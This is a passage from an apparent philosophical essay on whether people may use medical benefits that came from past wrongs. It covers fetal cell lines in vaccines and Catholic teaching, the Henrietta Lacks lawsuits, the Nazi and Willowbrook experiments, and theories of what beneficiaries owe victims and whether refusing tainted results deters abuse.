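Leonard Hayflick started the WI-38 line at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia in 1962, though the Academy dates it to 1964. According to the Academy, the parents chose abortion because they felt they had too many children. MRC-5 came from a 27-year-old British woman who had an abortion at fourteen weeks for "psychiatric reasons." So neither abortion seems to have happened for the sake of a vaccine.

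The rubella vaccine has a second connection with abortion, because the virus in it came from an aborted fetus that had caught the disease from its mother. The 27 in the strain's name, RA 27/3, means that it came from the twenty-seventh fetus the researchers examined.

HEK293 cells play a different role in making the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses an adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds, to carry a coronavirus gene into the body. The vaccine's developers removed a gene the adenovirus needs to multiply. HEK293 cells contain a working copy of that gene, so the virus can multiply in the factory but not in the person who receives the vaccine. *Which Vaccine?*, a paper on religious freedom and vaccination policy, lists the Johnson & Johnson vaccine as another product of HEK293, but that company grew its vaccine in PER.C6, a cell line from the retina of a different fetus.

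None of these vaccines needs a new abortion for each batch. WI-38 cells can divide only about 50 times, but 50 doublings turn one cell into about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰), or roughly a tonne of cells if each weighs a billionth of a gram. HEK293 cells can divide indefinitely. Some demand for new lines remains, though. In 2015 Chinese scientists reported a new line for vaccine production, Walvax-2, derived from another aborted fetus.

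### The objection to abortion, and the missing consent

The Catholic objection starts from the moral status of the fetus. *Dignitas Personae* (2008), an official statement on bioethics from the Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, teaches that unborn humans have the dignity of persons and are owed the same respect as children after birth. Killing one is therefore a grave injustice that a good medical purpose cannot excuse. Someone who accepts this teaching believes WI-38 exists because a doctor killed a child.

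Many other people believe that a fetus, at least early in pregnancy, does not have the moral status of a child, or that a woman may end a pregnancy even if it does. On either view, the cell lines' origin involved no wrongful killing, so using them cannot make anyone complicit in one.

They may still object that nobody asked the women for consent. *The 'Ethical' COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* notes that researchers at the time quite often used fetal tissue without the woman's consent, and that the records describe the HEK293 fetus as "of unknown family history." Like the complaint about Henrietta Lacks's cells, this objection doesn't depend on any view of abortion, and it calls for a different remedy than an objection to abortion does. A new fetal cell line made with the woman's full consent would satisfy someone who cares only about consent, but someone who thinks abortion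 is killing would consider it worse than the old lines because it would involve another killing.

### What the Vatican said

In 2003 Debra Vinnedge, who ran the American campaign group Children of God for Life, wrote to Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI. Catholic parents were asking to have their children excused from these vaccines, and schools and courts often challenged the requests because the Church had no formal guidance on the subject. The Academy replied with its 2005 text.

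The Academy judged that companies act wrongly in principle when they make and sell such vaccines, partly because this could encourage more abortions. It judged parents and doctors who use the vaccines much less harshly. Their cooperation in the original abortion is material, mediate and very remote, though they are more closely involved with the companies' sales.

They should therefore use an alternative vaccine if there is one. If there isn't, they have a duty to press governments and health systems for one, and to campaign for it in writing and through the media. Meanwhile, they should go without the vaccine if that poses no significant risk to children or the wider population. If the danger is considerable, they may use the vaccine "on a temporary basis."

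The Academy considers this exception especially strong for rubella, which can severely harm a fetus if a pregnant woman catches it. It cites a 1964 American epidemic that led to more than 11,000 miscarriages and abortions and the deaths of 2,100 newborns. Parents who refuse the vaccine because they oppose abortion could therefore help cause abortions, and the Academy holds them responsible if they do.

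*Dignitas Personae* was stricter with researchers. Some ethics committees let scientists use fetal material if they had no part in the abortion. The Congregation replied that this independence is necessary but may not be enough, because a scientist who condemns an injustice and then builds on it contradicts himself. It concluded that researchers have a duty to refuse such material, even if they have no connection with the people who produced it. Parents may use a vaccine when their children's health is in danger, but everyone must make their disagreement known and ask for other vaccines. An employee with no say in which cells a laboratory uses is less responsible than the people who choose them.

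In 2017 the Academy softened its position. It said that people who use these vaccines today do not cooperate in abortion in any morally relevant way, and that the duty to vaccinate for other people's safety is no less urgent. The B.C. Catholic's *No morally relevant cooperation between vaccines and abortion* quotes the Academy as saying that the 2005 text might soon need revising.

The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith returned to the older language in its *Note on the morality of using some anti-Covid-19 vaccines* (December 2020). It called the use of the vaccines remote passive material cooperation and accepted it because the pandemic was a grave danger and people often couldn't get a vaccine without this history, in some cases because health authorities gave them no choice. It added that using the vaccines must not imply approval of abortion and assumes that the user opposes it.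 It urged companies and health agencies to provide alternatives, but did not repeat the instruction that individuals should ask for them. It also said that people who refused the vaccines on grounds of conscience must do their utmost to avoid infecting others.

Austriaco (2021), in *Prudential Use of the Morally Controversial COVID-19 Vaccines*, reports that most orthodox Catholic moral theologians do not consider using the vaccines intrinsically evil, so each person has to decide prudently whether to be vaccinated.

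"Passive cooperation" is a strange term for being vaccinated. The Academy defines it as failing to prevent or denounce a wrong when one had a duty to do so. Nobody vaccinated in 2021 could have prevented an abortion in 1972, so they could only have failed to denounce it. A mother who vaccinates her son but writes to the health minister to ask for a different vaccine has denounced it, so it is hard to see how she passively cooperates. The Academy also said that using the vaccines involves very mild and remote active cooperation, but it did not explain how an injection could assist an abortion performed decades earlier.

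The Vatican's practical advice makes more sense as advice about appropriation. Someone who protests while using the vaccine is less likely to grow comfortable with its origin. *Cooperation with Evil Reconsidered* similarly proposes combining the older theologians' tolerance of material cooperation with concrete steps to reduce the suffering of vulnerable people.

### The comparison with Nazi experiments

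*The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine* goes further than any of the Vatican statements. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that the abortions were wrong, or that taking the tissue without consent was.
2. The Nazi experiments were certainly wrong, yet current codes of research ethics allow scientists to use the results when the benefit is great enough and they acknowledge what happened.
3. So a causal link to a past wrong does not by itself make present research wrong.
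4. In a pandemic, delay costs lives.
5. So using the cell lines to develop vaccines is acceptable, and even required if it is likely to produce more safe vaccines sooner.

The third step is convincing. The cell lines are also an easier case than the Nazi data in one respect, because Rascher froze prisoners to get his measurements, while nobody seems to have ended these pregnancies to get cells.

Other differences weaken the comparison. The Nazi regime is gone, but abortion is legal and common in many countries. Opponents of abortion can worry that using the cells makes them appear to accept what they consider the continuing killing of children, whereas Hayward could not have made anyone more tolerant of a camp that had closed in 1945. Unlike a temperature reading, a cell line is also living material descended from the fetus's body, and Catholic teaching requires the same respect for a fetus's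 remains as for any other human corpse. Pernkopf's paintings may be a closer comparison than Rascher's tables.

The codes also give the argument less support than it needs. The American Medical Association's exception, which the paper quotes, applies only when there is no alternative, and by the end of 2020 there were vaccines produced without fetal cells. According to the paper, however, those vaccines were in short supply, and the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine had to be kept at −70 °C, which made it difficult to distribute. This was a good reason to develop several kinds of vaccine at once, but alternatives still existed, even though they couldn't meet the whole need.

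More importantly, a rule that permits something does not require it. The requirement comes from the fourth step, which is about saving lives and would be just as strong without the Nazi comparison. Someone who rejects all use of the Nazi data, as Raymond Fink did, can consistently reject the comparison too. That person would then have to justify their position given that people died waiting for a vaccine.

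For an ordinary patient in 2021, the paper's conclusion seems right even if abortion is a serious wrong. Getting the vaccine did not cause the original abortions and could protect other people. The case for making new cell lines from further abortions is much weaker for anyone who shares the Catholic view, because those abortions haven't happened yet.

### What brings a user closer to the wrong

*Religious Concerns About COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that Robert Orr judges complicity by timing, proximity, certainty, knowledge and intent. These criteria help measure how closely a person is connected to a particular act, but a buyer or patient usually needs to know what would strengthen that connection now.

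Payment is the clearest way for a user to take part in a wrong, as with the soap that Colb won't buy. A patient who gets the rubella vaccine, by contrast, pays nothing to the doctors who performed the abortions in the 1960s. She or her government does pay the manufacturer, which matters if she thinks that growing vaccines in cells derived from those abortions is itself wrong. So she has to decide which wrong concerns her before she can tell whether her money supports it.

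Repeat demand can involve a user in the wrong even if no money changes hands. A laboratory that needs fresh fetal tissue every month gives a clinic a reason to keep supplying it, and may give the clinic's staff another reason to think well of their work. A company that grows vaccines from a frozen stock of WI-38 cells needs no more fetal tissue. If the stock runs low and the company orders a new fetal cell line, it creates new demand for tissue, even though its customers may not notice a difference in the vaccine.

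Open approval matters most when the wrong is continuing and the person approving has influence. If a famous hospital praises a supplier that is mistreating people, it may help the supplier keep its other customers. A patient who is privately grateful for her treatment gives no such help. She can even say publicly that the treatment works, as long as she doesn't suggest that this excuses the wrong done in developing it.

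An available substitute takes away the user's excuse without increasing what the user contributes. In 2005, according to the Academy, American parents had no alternative to the rubella vaccine made with fetal cells, while Japan had vaccines grown in cells from rabbits and quail. If an American and a Japanese mother had both chosen the vaccine made with WI-38, they would have had the same connection with the abortion in the 1960s. But only the Japanese mother could have protected her child without it, so if she shared the Academy's view of abortion, she would have needed another good reason to choose the WI-38 vaccine, such as her child's allergy to the alternative.

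## What those who benefit owe to those who were wronged

A patient can use a treatment that came from wrongdoing without taking part in that wrongdoing, and still owe the victims something. Several philosophers think that benefiting from an injustice can create such an obligation, even for someone who never asked to benefit. Much of their argument has been about an example involving a driveway.

In 1975 the American philosopher Robert Fullinwider imagined a man who goes on holiday. While he is away, his neighbour pays a company to repave the neighbour's own driveway and leaves a note for the workers. An enemy of the neighbour swaps the note, so the workers pave the man's driveway instead, and the enemy then disappears. Fullinwider thought it would be kind of the man to pay his neighbour, but that he had no duty to because he hadn't chosen to benefit.

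Butt, in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), replies that the case persuades people only because it seems to demand all or nothing. Suppose the job cost £500, and the man would never have spent that much. Charging him £500 would make him a victim too. But if he would happily have paid £200, he can give his neighbour £200 and be no worse off than if nobody had touched the note. Butt thinks he should, for roughly these reasons:

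1. To condemn an act as unjust is partly to condemn what it did to its victims.
2. Someone who means this must be willing to help undo the damage, as long as doing so doesn't leave him worse off than if the act had never happened.
3. Someone who keeps what he gained from the act, when the victim is still out of pocket and nobody else will pay, is not willing to do this.
4. So he can't both keep the gain and sincerely condemn the act.

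As Butt puts it, "The refusal undermines the condemnation."

The second step is the weakest. People can sincerely condemn burglary without offering to replace a stranger's television, so Butt has to explain why someone who gains from a wrong must do more than everyone else who disapproves of it. In his example, four people farm plots on an island, and each needs 200 kilos of a root crop to live. One diverts an underground river to steal water, but she makes a mistake, ruins her own crop and dies. The diversion leaves a second farmer with no crop and gives a third 400 kilos instead of 200. The fourth has her usual 700 kilos because she works from dawn to dusk. She can most easily spare 200 kilos for the starving farmer, but it seems fairer to ask the third, whose extra 200 came from the diverted water.

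### How much to give up

Butt limits the debt to what the beneficiary gained. Goodin and Barry set the same limit and work out what it implies when the numbers of winners and losers differ. In their example, a man got into Harvard because his father paid a bribe. He can't return his education, so he should pay its cash value to the applicant who lost the place. If ten students got in through bribes and ten others lost their places, nobody may know who displaced whom, but the ten who gained can pay into a fund for the ten who lost.

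In one of Goodin and Barry's cases, ten students are admitted through bribery, but there is only one victim. One student's payment might compensate the victim fully, but Goodin and Barry think all ten should still give up everything they gained. The surplus could pay for better checks on admissions. If the gains are too small to cover the victim's loss, they suggest that taxpayers make up the difference, since a small cost to each taxpayer is easier to bear than a large loss to one innocent person.

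Goodin and Barry also consider someone who isn't sure that his gain came from a wrong. One solution is to pay in proportion to the probability that it did. A man who gained $100,000 and thinks there is a 30 percent chance it came from a bribe would pay $30,000. This could suit a company that can't tell whether an old research material came from a patient who never consented, but it would give the company a reason not to look very hard. Goodin and Barry therefore add a duty to investigate.

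### When keeping a gain continues the harm

Not everyone who gains from a wrong owes its victims something. Barry and Wiens (2014), in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, compare two cases in which someone gains by accident. In one, Susan receives a car as a gift and learns that the giver stole it from John. In the other, a man escaping a terrorist's bomb runs into a café and meets Susan. They become business partners and grow rich. Susan should return the car, but it would be odd to say that she owes the people injured by the bomb her fortune.

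Barry and Wiens explain the difference by asking whether keeping the gain helps sustain the harm. While Susan has the car, John still lacks something that is rightfully his. Her business takes nothing from the bomb's victims. The same test applies to people who gain from an unfair institution. If a law firm holds women back, the men it promotes owe something to those women, even if nobody can say which woman would have had which job.

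On this view, the debt ends when somebody compensates the victim. If the thief pays John for the car, Susan may keep whatever the thief gave her. This conflicts with the Harvard case, in which all ten students must pay even though one payment would be enough. Christian Barry co-wrote both papers, which appeared in the same year. Barry and Wiens have the better answer, at least for people who benefit innocently, because once John has been paid, it is hard to see whom Susan would wrong by keeping what the thief gave her.

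### Whether benefit alone creates a debt

Huseby (2015), in *Should the beneficiaries pay?*, rejects the beneficiary pays principle, both for climate change and in general. According to Barry and Kirby (2017), in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, Huseby agrees that people who gain from a wrong often ought to help its victims, but thinks this is usually for reasons other than the gain itself, such as that they are rich enough to help easily or are holding the victim's property.

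Another critic, Carl Knight, thinks the real reason is luck. The victim had bad luck and the beneficiary had good luck, and it is unfair for people to do worse than others through luck alone. On that view, lucky people would owe help to unlucky people in general, so it would be unfair to single out those who gained from a wrong. Suppose one company earns $1 million from cells that a doctor took without asking, and another earns $1 million from a mould that blew in through a window. A duty that fell only on those who gained from a wrong would make the first company pay but not the second, even though both were lucky.

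Tying compensation to what others gained would be even more unfair to the victims. Saul Krugman's hepatitis experiments on children at Willowbrook may have contributed little to today's vaccine. It would be absurd to say those children are owed less because their suffering was less useful.

Barry and Kirby answer that benefit is only one source of duties. The Willowbrook children have a claim against the institution and the state whether or not anyone profited. Benefit helps determine who else owes them something. Barry and Kirby also point out that luck can't explain why the promoted men owe something to the women in their own firm, and not just to unlucky people anywhere.

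Haydar and Øverland (2014), in *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice*, take the middle position that an innocent gain creates a strong duty only when other factors are present. This seems right. A woman who has had Sims's fistula operation has gained a great deal, but she took nothing from Anarcha and may have no money. Her gain gives her a reason to care about what happened in Montgomery, and perhaps to support a memorial, but it hardly obliges her to pay compensation. A company that knowingly earns money from something a victim never agreed to give has a much weaker case for paying nothing.

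### Henrietta Lacks's cells

In 1951 Henrietta Lacks, a Black tobacco farmer and mother of five, went to Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore to be treated for cervical cancer. Doctors in a segregated ward took samples of her tumour without her knowledge and gave them to George Gey, a researcher there who had spent years trying to grow human cells outside the body. Other patients' cells had soon died, but hers kept dividing. Gey sent the cells to colleagues who asked for them. Lacks died that October, aged 31.

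Laboratories still grow Henrietta Lacks's cells, which they call HeLa. Researchers used them to test the polio vaccine, and the University of Maryland also credits them with helping scientists to map the human genome and to develop IVF, COVID-19 vaccines and vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV). In the 1980s German researchers found in her cells one of the two HPV types that cause most cervical cancers.

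Henrietta Lacks's family learned about the HeLa cells only in the 1970s, when researchers wanted blood samples from them. CBS News reports that Johns Hopkins says it never sold or profited from the cells, though many companies have patented ways of using them.

In March 2013 scientists in Germany published the HeLa genome online without asking Henrietta Lacks's family, then took it down after protests. The American National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached an agreement with the family that August. Researchers who want the full genome data must apply to the NIH, and two of her relatives sit on the committee that reviews the applications. Scientists who use the data must also thank the family in their papers. The agreement included no payment, and it covered the genome data but not the cells, which laboratories could go on buying.

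Henrietta Lacks's family then had some control but no money. Some users of her cells have since given money voluntarily. In 2020 the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whose scientists had used HeLa cells for decades, made a six-figure gift to the Henrietta Lacks Foundation. The foundation gives grants to her descendants and to other people whom researchers used without their consent. But most of the pressure to pay has come from lawsuits by her estate, which her grandson Ron Lacks represents.

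| Company | Year of suit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thermo Fisher Scientific | 2021 | Settled in 2023 |
| Ultragenyx | 2023 | Still open in March 2026 |
| Novartis | 2024 | Settled in early 2026 |
| Viatris | 2024 | Settled in March 2026 |

In the first suit, the family accused Thermo Fisher's leaders of making billions from a racist medical system (Skene, 2023). The estate wanted the company's profits from the cells and a court order barring it from using them without the estate's permission, according to pharmaphorum's *Ultragenyx is latest biotech sued over HeLa cell use*. Thermo Fisher argued that the estate had sued too late, but settled before a court ruled on that argument.

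PBS (2026) and Insurance Journal's *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman's Cells in Drug Research* (2026) report that the terms of the Novartis and Viatris settlements are confidential, and so are Thermo Fisher's. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the companies paid a share of their profits or just enough to avoid a trial.

The Ultragenyx suit has produced the most case law. The company develops gene therapies and uses HeLa cells to make the viruses that carry genes into patients. The estate says this amounts to "treating Mrs Lacks' body as a mere manufacturing tool without consent," according to pharmaphorum's *Judge says Ultragenyx must face Henrietta Lacks estate suit*. The estate is suing for unjust enrichment, which in Maryland requires that the plaintiff gave the defendant a benefit, that the defendant knew about it, and that keeping it without paying would be unfair.

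In May 2024 Judge Deborah Boardman refused to dismiss the case, the ABA Journal reported. She called this a "modest conclusion" because she had decided only that the estate could win if its allegations were true. In her March 2025 order in *Lacks v. Ultragenyx Pharmaceutical, Inc.*, she rejected Ultragenyx's attempt to win on the written pleadings alone and denied it an early appeal.

Doctors in 1951 often took tissue without asking, and pharmaphorum notes that this was not illegal. This is one difficulty for the estate, but the Lawyers' Committee (2023), a civil rights group supporting the estate, described the cells as illegally obtained. It argued that if Ultragenyx won, others who profit from historic injustices would feel free not to pay.

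A second difficulty is whether patients own their cells. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's highest court ruled that a leukaemia patient did not own the cells his doctor had turned into a patented cell line, but that he could sue the doctor for hiding a financial interest in them. The ruling doesn't bind courts in Maryland, but it shows how a patient can have a valid complaint about consent without having a right to the profits.

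The companies' best moral defence would be that they received the cells innocently and built their plans around them. The law sometimes protects people who do this. But CBS News reports that the family's lawyers argued Thermo Fisher went on selling the results long after the cells' origin was well known. A company that started using HeLa cells after reading about Lacks can't claim it didn't know where they came from.

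### Why technology is a hard case

Someone who returns a stolen car no longer has it, but Ultragenyx could hand over every HeLa cell in its freezers and still know everything it had learned from them. It can offer only money or some control over what happens next. The AI company Anthropic likewise paid authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic* without giving up its models.

Barry and Wiens's test gives different results for the cells and the knowledge. HeLa cells descend directly from the sample the doctors took, so if Lacks had a claim to that sample, a company holding a vial of them is a bit like Susan with the car. But it would be strange to say that Lacks's family has a claim to the fact that HPV causes cervical cancer, or that a girl who gets the vaccine is keeping something of theirs.

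The benefits have also spread widely. If the family were owed $10 million and 500 million people had benefited, each would owe two cents, far less than it would cost to collect. Some of those people would be Lacks's own descendants, who get polio vaccines too. For debts like this, Goodin and Barry's suggestion of using taxes is the only practical one.

The passage of time also makes it harder to say who has benefited. The philosopher Simon Caney, writing about climate change, points out that without the industrial revolution, different people would have been born, so nobody alive today is better off than they would otherwise have been. Old medical advances raise a similar problem, since different people would have met and married if the polio vaccine had arrived two years later. Barry and Kirby reply that someone can benefit by being put in a good state, such as being free of polio, even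 if she would never have existed otherwise.

The victims may also be dead, a case that Barry and Wiens deliberately leave out. Lacks has an estate and a family that can sue, but Anarcha, Lucy and Betsey have no estate or list of heirs. Goodin and Barry argue that not knowing whom to pay doesn't cancel the duty to give up the gain. Their argument is more convincing for a company with a large profit than for a surgeon on a salary. A hospital that earned money from Sims's operation could reasonably spend some of it on fistula repairs for women who can't afford them, though this would help people like his victims rather than the victims themselves.

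### Three ways to divide $10 million

Even if everyone agrees that someone should pay, who pays depends greatly on the rule chosen. Imagine that a hospital took a patient's cells without asking and gave them to a supplier. The supplier hid their origin by selling them under a false name to a drug company and several universities, which bought them in good faith. A court decides that the patient's family should get $10 million.

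Suppose the hospital bears 80 percent of the blame and the supplier 20 percent. The supplier made $30 million from the cells and the drug company $70 million. The universities used 7,000 of the 10,000 vials, the drug company 2,000, and the hospital and the supplier 500 each.

| Who pays | By profit | By use | By wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $0 | $0.5 million | $8 million |
| Supplier | $3 million | $0.5 million | $2 million |
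| Drug company | $7 million | $2 million | $0 |
| Universities | $0 | $7 million | $0 |

If each party pays in proportion to its profit, the hospital pays nothing, although it took the cells. The Lacks lawsuits have worked rather like this, because the estate sued companies and not Johns Hopkins. If each party pays in proportion to its use, the universities pay the most, although they made no money and did nothing wrong, and they would probably do less research as a result. But use is easier to measure, because vials can be counted, while companies can argue for years about which profits came from which cells.

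Dividing by wrongdoing seems fairest, and Butt agrees that wrongdoers should generally pay first. But that rule fails if the wrongdoers can't pay. If the hospital has closed, the family is $8 million short. The supplier and the drug company could then cover the gap in proportion to their profits, paying $2.4 million and $5.6 million. With the $2 million it already owed, the supplier would pay $4.4 million in total. Neither company would pay more than it had gained, and the universities would pay nothing. In most cases, this combination seems better than any of the three rules alone.

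Goodin and Barry might ask for more than $10 million, since they think beneficiaries should give up their whole gain even when the victim's loss is smaller. How much more depends on what counts as the gain. Only part of the drug company's $70 million came from failing to ask for consent, since its scientists also did a lot of work. Butt would compare what happened with what would have happened if everyone had dealt fairly with each other. If the patient would have agreed in return for 2 percent of the profits, the company gained only $1.4 million from the wrong. If she would have agreed for nothing, it gained no money from the wrong, though the hospital still wronged her by not asking.

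Barry and Kirby would also allow a broader measure that counts good things the process caused even if the company might have got them anyway. That could bring the figure much closer to $70 million. Ultragenyx illustrates the opposite problem, because it had no gene therapy on the market when the estate sued it in 2023. A rule based on past profits from the cells might therefore have required it to pay almost nothing, even though it expected revenue of $425 million to $450 million that year.

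### Being glad of the result

Paying a fair share doesn't settle how someone should feel about the gain. In *The View from Here* (2013), the philosopher R. Jay Wallace asks whether people can be glad of something that depended on a terrible event without also affirming the event.

He discusses an example from Derek Parfit, in which a girl of fourteen decides to have a child when she should have waited. Years later she loves her son. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, so she can't wholeheartedly wish that she had, even though she still thinks her decision was a mistake. Wallace's general argument is roughly this:

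1. People are so attached to some things, such as their children and their own lives, that on balance they prefer a past that includes them.
2. Someone with this preference is committed to preferring a past that also includes whatever those things required.
3. Some of what they required was terrible.
4. So people are committed to affirming terrible things.

Wallace accepts this conclusion. He means that people can't fully regret the terrible things, not that those things were good or justified. He thinks comfortable people are often in this position, which he calls the "bourgeois predicament," because the lives they value depend on social injustice.

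Janna Thompson, whose work Butt discusses, gave one answer in 2000, before Wallace's book. She argued that people can regret how they came to have something without regretting that they have it, and that they would prefer to have come by it fairly. Wallace could reply that this is impossible for some things, because a different history would have produced different people.

Many technologies, though, could have been developed fairly. A woman whom the HPV vaccine protects can wish that the doctors had asked Lacks for permission. The research needed the cells, but nobody had to take them without asking. So unless Lacks would have refused, Wallace's second step doesn't apply to the woman, who can regret the wrong completely and still be glad of the vaccine.

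It does apply to a fisherman who survives because of a suit that John Hayward could have designed only with the Dachau cooling curves. In *Morally, Should We Prefer Never to Have Existed?*, published the same year as Wallace's book, Saul Smilansky treats the benefit and the wrong in such cases as inseparable. He finds a strong case that people should prefer a world without the great atrocities, even if they would not exist in it. By that reasoning, the fisherman should prefer that Rascher had never frozen anyone, even though the fisherman himself would then have drowned.

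This moral judgment seems right, since Rascher killed at least 80 people by some counts and the fisherman is one man. But the fisherman can make that judgment and still be glad to be alive. Nobody could reasonably expect his feelings to match it exactly, and his gladness doesn't mean he approves of the experiments.

Butt thinks Thompson's kind of regret isn't enough if it stops at words. Someone who inherits a house through another person's fraud can't just say he's sorry and keep the house. The fisherman can't give back his life, and no one should ask him to. The company that sells the suit, however, could give some of its profits to survivors of the camps while any are still alive.

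## Does accepting the benefit encourage more wrongdoing?

Even if a company that sells survival suits gave its profits to survivors of the camps, its use of Rascher's measurements may lead other experimenters to conclude that the world will use theirs too. This deterrence argument is a prediction about behaviour, so evidence can count against it. If refusing a tainted result would prevent nothing, the argument on its own gives no reason to refuse.

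### How much refusal has to prevent

On this argument, people should refuse when the harm they can expect to prevent is greater than the benefit they give up. Let Δ*p* be the amount by which refusal lowers the probability of a future wrong, *H* the harm that wrong would do, *B* the benefit of using the tainted result, and *s* the share of that benefit that a clean substitute could supply. Then people should refuse if

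Δ*p* × *H* > (1 − *s*) × *B*

The table shows this calculation for two cases, using invented numbers. In the first, a regime that killed prisoners to get its measurements fell decades ago, so refusing to use them can only slightly discourage some other government. In the second, doctors are still running dangerous trials without consent and badly want leading journals to publish them.

| | Ended regime | Active researchers |
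|---|---|---|
| Lives the result could save (*B*) | 20 | 10 |
| Share a clean substitute could save (*s*) | 50% | 80% |
| Lives given up by refusing | 10 | 2 |
| Fall in the chance of another wrong (Δ*p*) | 0.001 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| Lives lost if it happens (*H*) | 300 | 30 |
| Expected lives that refusal protects | 0.003 | 6 |

Refusal does far more harm than it prevents in the case of the ended regime, and much less in the case of the active researchers. Refusing the old measurements would be justified only if it cut the chance of another atrocity by more than 3.3 percentage points (10/300), and leaving a graph out of a paper on survival suits is unlikely to do that. Even if murdering a prisoner counted as a hundred times worse than failing to save a sailor, refusal would protect the equivalent of only 0.3 lives.

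The answer for the active researchers depends on how many journals refuse. If only one does, the doctors will publish somewhere else, so Δ*p* may be close to zero. Refusing also does almost no harm in that case, because other doctors can still read the paper. Journals that refuse together can do a lot of good or a lot of harm.

The inequality also explains why the AMA insists on replacing tainted data whenever ethical research can serve the same purpose. If a substitute supplies the whole benefit, we lose nothing by refusing the tainted data, so even a tiny deterrent effect justifies refusing it.

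### Beecher's proposal

Henry Beecher, whose 1966 article described 22 dubious American studies, wanted journals to refuse such work even when its data was valuable. In the same article, he reported judging 12 of 100 consecutive studies of people in one excellent journal unethical. According to *Public Health Classics*, a scholarly article he published in 1959 had drawn little attention, and in 1965 he took his concerns to a group of journalists in Michigan.

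Beecher argued that "failure to obtain publication would discourage unethical experimentation." He also feared a moral loss to medicine if such research were published. Brackbill and Hellegers recount in *Ethics and Editors* that he thought publishing it was as unjustified as a court's accepting unconstitutionally obtained evidence.

Deterrence is plausible for the people Beecher had in mind, because university doctors need publications to get jobs, promotion and higher pay, and editors decide what is published. It is much less plausible for Rascher, who was reporting to Himmler. Freedman (1995), in *Research, Unethical*, notes that governments commissioned some of the worst experiments, often for reasons of national security, and that scientists' refusal to use the results could not have deterred those governments.

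But Beecher took many of his examples from published papers, so if editors had followed his advice earlier, he would have had much less evidence of what his colleagues were doing. Refusal could even make Δ*p* negative if researchers who expect to be refused hide their methods and nobody stops them.

### Willowbrook

One of Beecher's examples was Saul Krugman's hepatitis experiments on children at Willowbrook. The New England Journal of Medicine had published reports of them in 1958 and 1959. *The Willowbrook Letters* (Goldby, Krugman and colleagues, 1971) began an argument among doctors in The Lancet about the experiments. Stephen Goldby wrote that every new reference to them added to their "apparent ethical respectability." He wanted such references to stop, or at least to be heavily qualified.

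Krugman defended the experiments on four grounds:

- New children would catch the same strains anyway, usually within 6 to 12 months.
- His special unit protected them from other infections common at Willowbrook, such as dysentery.
- They would probably have no obvious symptoms and then become immune.
- He admitted only children whose parents had given informed consent.

He added that his measles research had clearly helped the residents. An epidemic in 1960 killed 60 children, but after his vaccine programme Willowbrook had no cases from 1963 onwards.

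M. H. Pappworth, a British doctor, replied that hepatitis was not inevitable, because injections of gamma globulin, a blood product containing antibodies, had cut it by more than 80 percent. The theologian Paul Ramsey dated routine injections for new patients to 1966, so Pappworth's reply applies most strongly to the later experiments. But Ramsey noted that doctors knew from the beginning that gamma globulin gave some protection. He also asked why Krugman had not sought volunteers among the nearly 1,000 staff, who could consent for themselves. Instead, the staff got routine injections before the children did.

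The parents' consent was doubtful too. Willowbrook closed to new patients in late 1964 because it was overcrowded, and parents received a letter saying there was no space. Some got a second letter, perhaps only a week later, offering a place if their child joined the hepatitis study. Parents who could not cope at home were hardly free to refuse this offer.

Krugman's team was still publishing in 1971, so refusing to cite the work could have influenced what it did next. But critics also learned about the work because it was published. Brackbill and Hellegers record that editors at first praised the studies, then reconsidered after readers objected, and that the commentary eventually grew longer than the original reports. Jay Katz, who also wanted the Nazi experiments republished, had argued for publishing unethical research so that people could debate it.

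But exposure worked slowly. Thirteen years passed between the first report and the exchange in The Lancet, and researchers went on infecting children for much of that time. Exposure also did little harm to Krugman's career. In 1983 he won a Lasker award, one of the highest honours in American medicine.

### What editors did

Franz Ingelfinger, who edited the New England Journal from 1967, tried to follow Beecher's suggestion. Other editors preferred to print scientifically sound but ethically dubious work beside a critical editorial. In *The Unethical In Medical Ethics*, Ingelfinger explains why he was uncomfortable with both choices. Flagrant abuses are easy to recognise, but he was unsure how to judge cases such as a trial of a gallstone drug in which patients taking a placebo would have two liver biopsies.

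Ingelfinger had reason to feel awkward about judging colleagues. Pappworth's book *Human Guinea Pigs* listed him for putting catheters into patients' liver veins without properly explaining why. Goldby complained that Ingelfinger had supported the Willowbrook work in a medical yearbook.

In 1975 the World Medical Association took Beecher's side by adding a rule to the Declaration of Helsinki, its code for research on people, that reports of experiments that break the code's principles "should not be accepted for publication." *The publication of ethically uncertain research* (Angelski, Fernandez and colleagues, 2012) dates the rule to 1964, but it does not appear in the original declaration, which Williams reprints in *The Declaration of Helsinki and public health* (2008).

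Public Citizen, an American campaign group, contrasts the rule with draft guidelines from another international body, under which editors only "should consider refusal." But the draft also suggested that drug regulators consider rejecting unethical data when a company applies to sell a product. That could be a much stronger deterrent, since a company may care more about selling a drug than publishing a paper.

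More editors have supported refusing unethical research than have checked for it. In 1977 Brackbill and Hellegers sent questionnaires to 138 medical editors, and 75 completed them. Of these, 58 agreed that journals should refuse clearly unethical research, but only 23 of the 58 told reviewers to check for it, and nine required proof that an ethics board had approved the study.

Thirty years later, Angelski and colleagues got answers from 34 of 103 editors. Most said they would always reject ethically uncertain work, and 27 agreed that they did so to deter people from submitting it. Only 13 told reviewers to recommend rejection on ethical grounds. Both surveys probably overstate editors' concern for ethics, because editors with no interest in it had less reason to reply.

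Slight evidence suggests that stricter journals get different papers. In 1977, 39 percent of articles in journals that required ethics approval mentioned informed consent, compared with 23 percent in other journals. But researchers who already asked for consent may have preferred the stricter journals, and others may only have added a sentence about consent, so the figures don't show that anyone treated patients differently.

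### Evidence that courts refuse

American courts have much more experience with refusing useful things because of how someone got them. Under the exclusionary rule, prosecutors generally cannot use evidence that police obtained by violating a defendant's constitutional rights. The Supreme Court applied the rule to federal cases in 1914 and extended it to state courts in 1961, in *Mapp v. Ohio*. According to the encyclopedia article *Exclusionary Rule*, all legal systems exclude some irrelevant or untrustworthy evidence, but this rule is unusual because it can exclude very good evidence.

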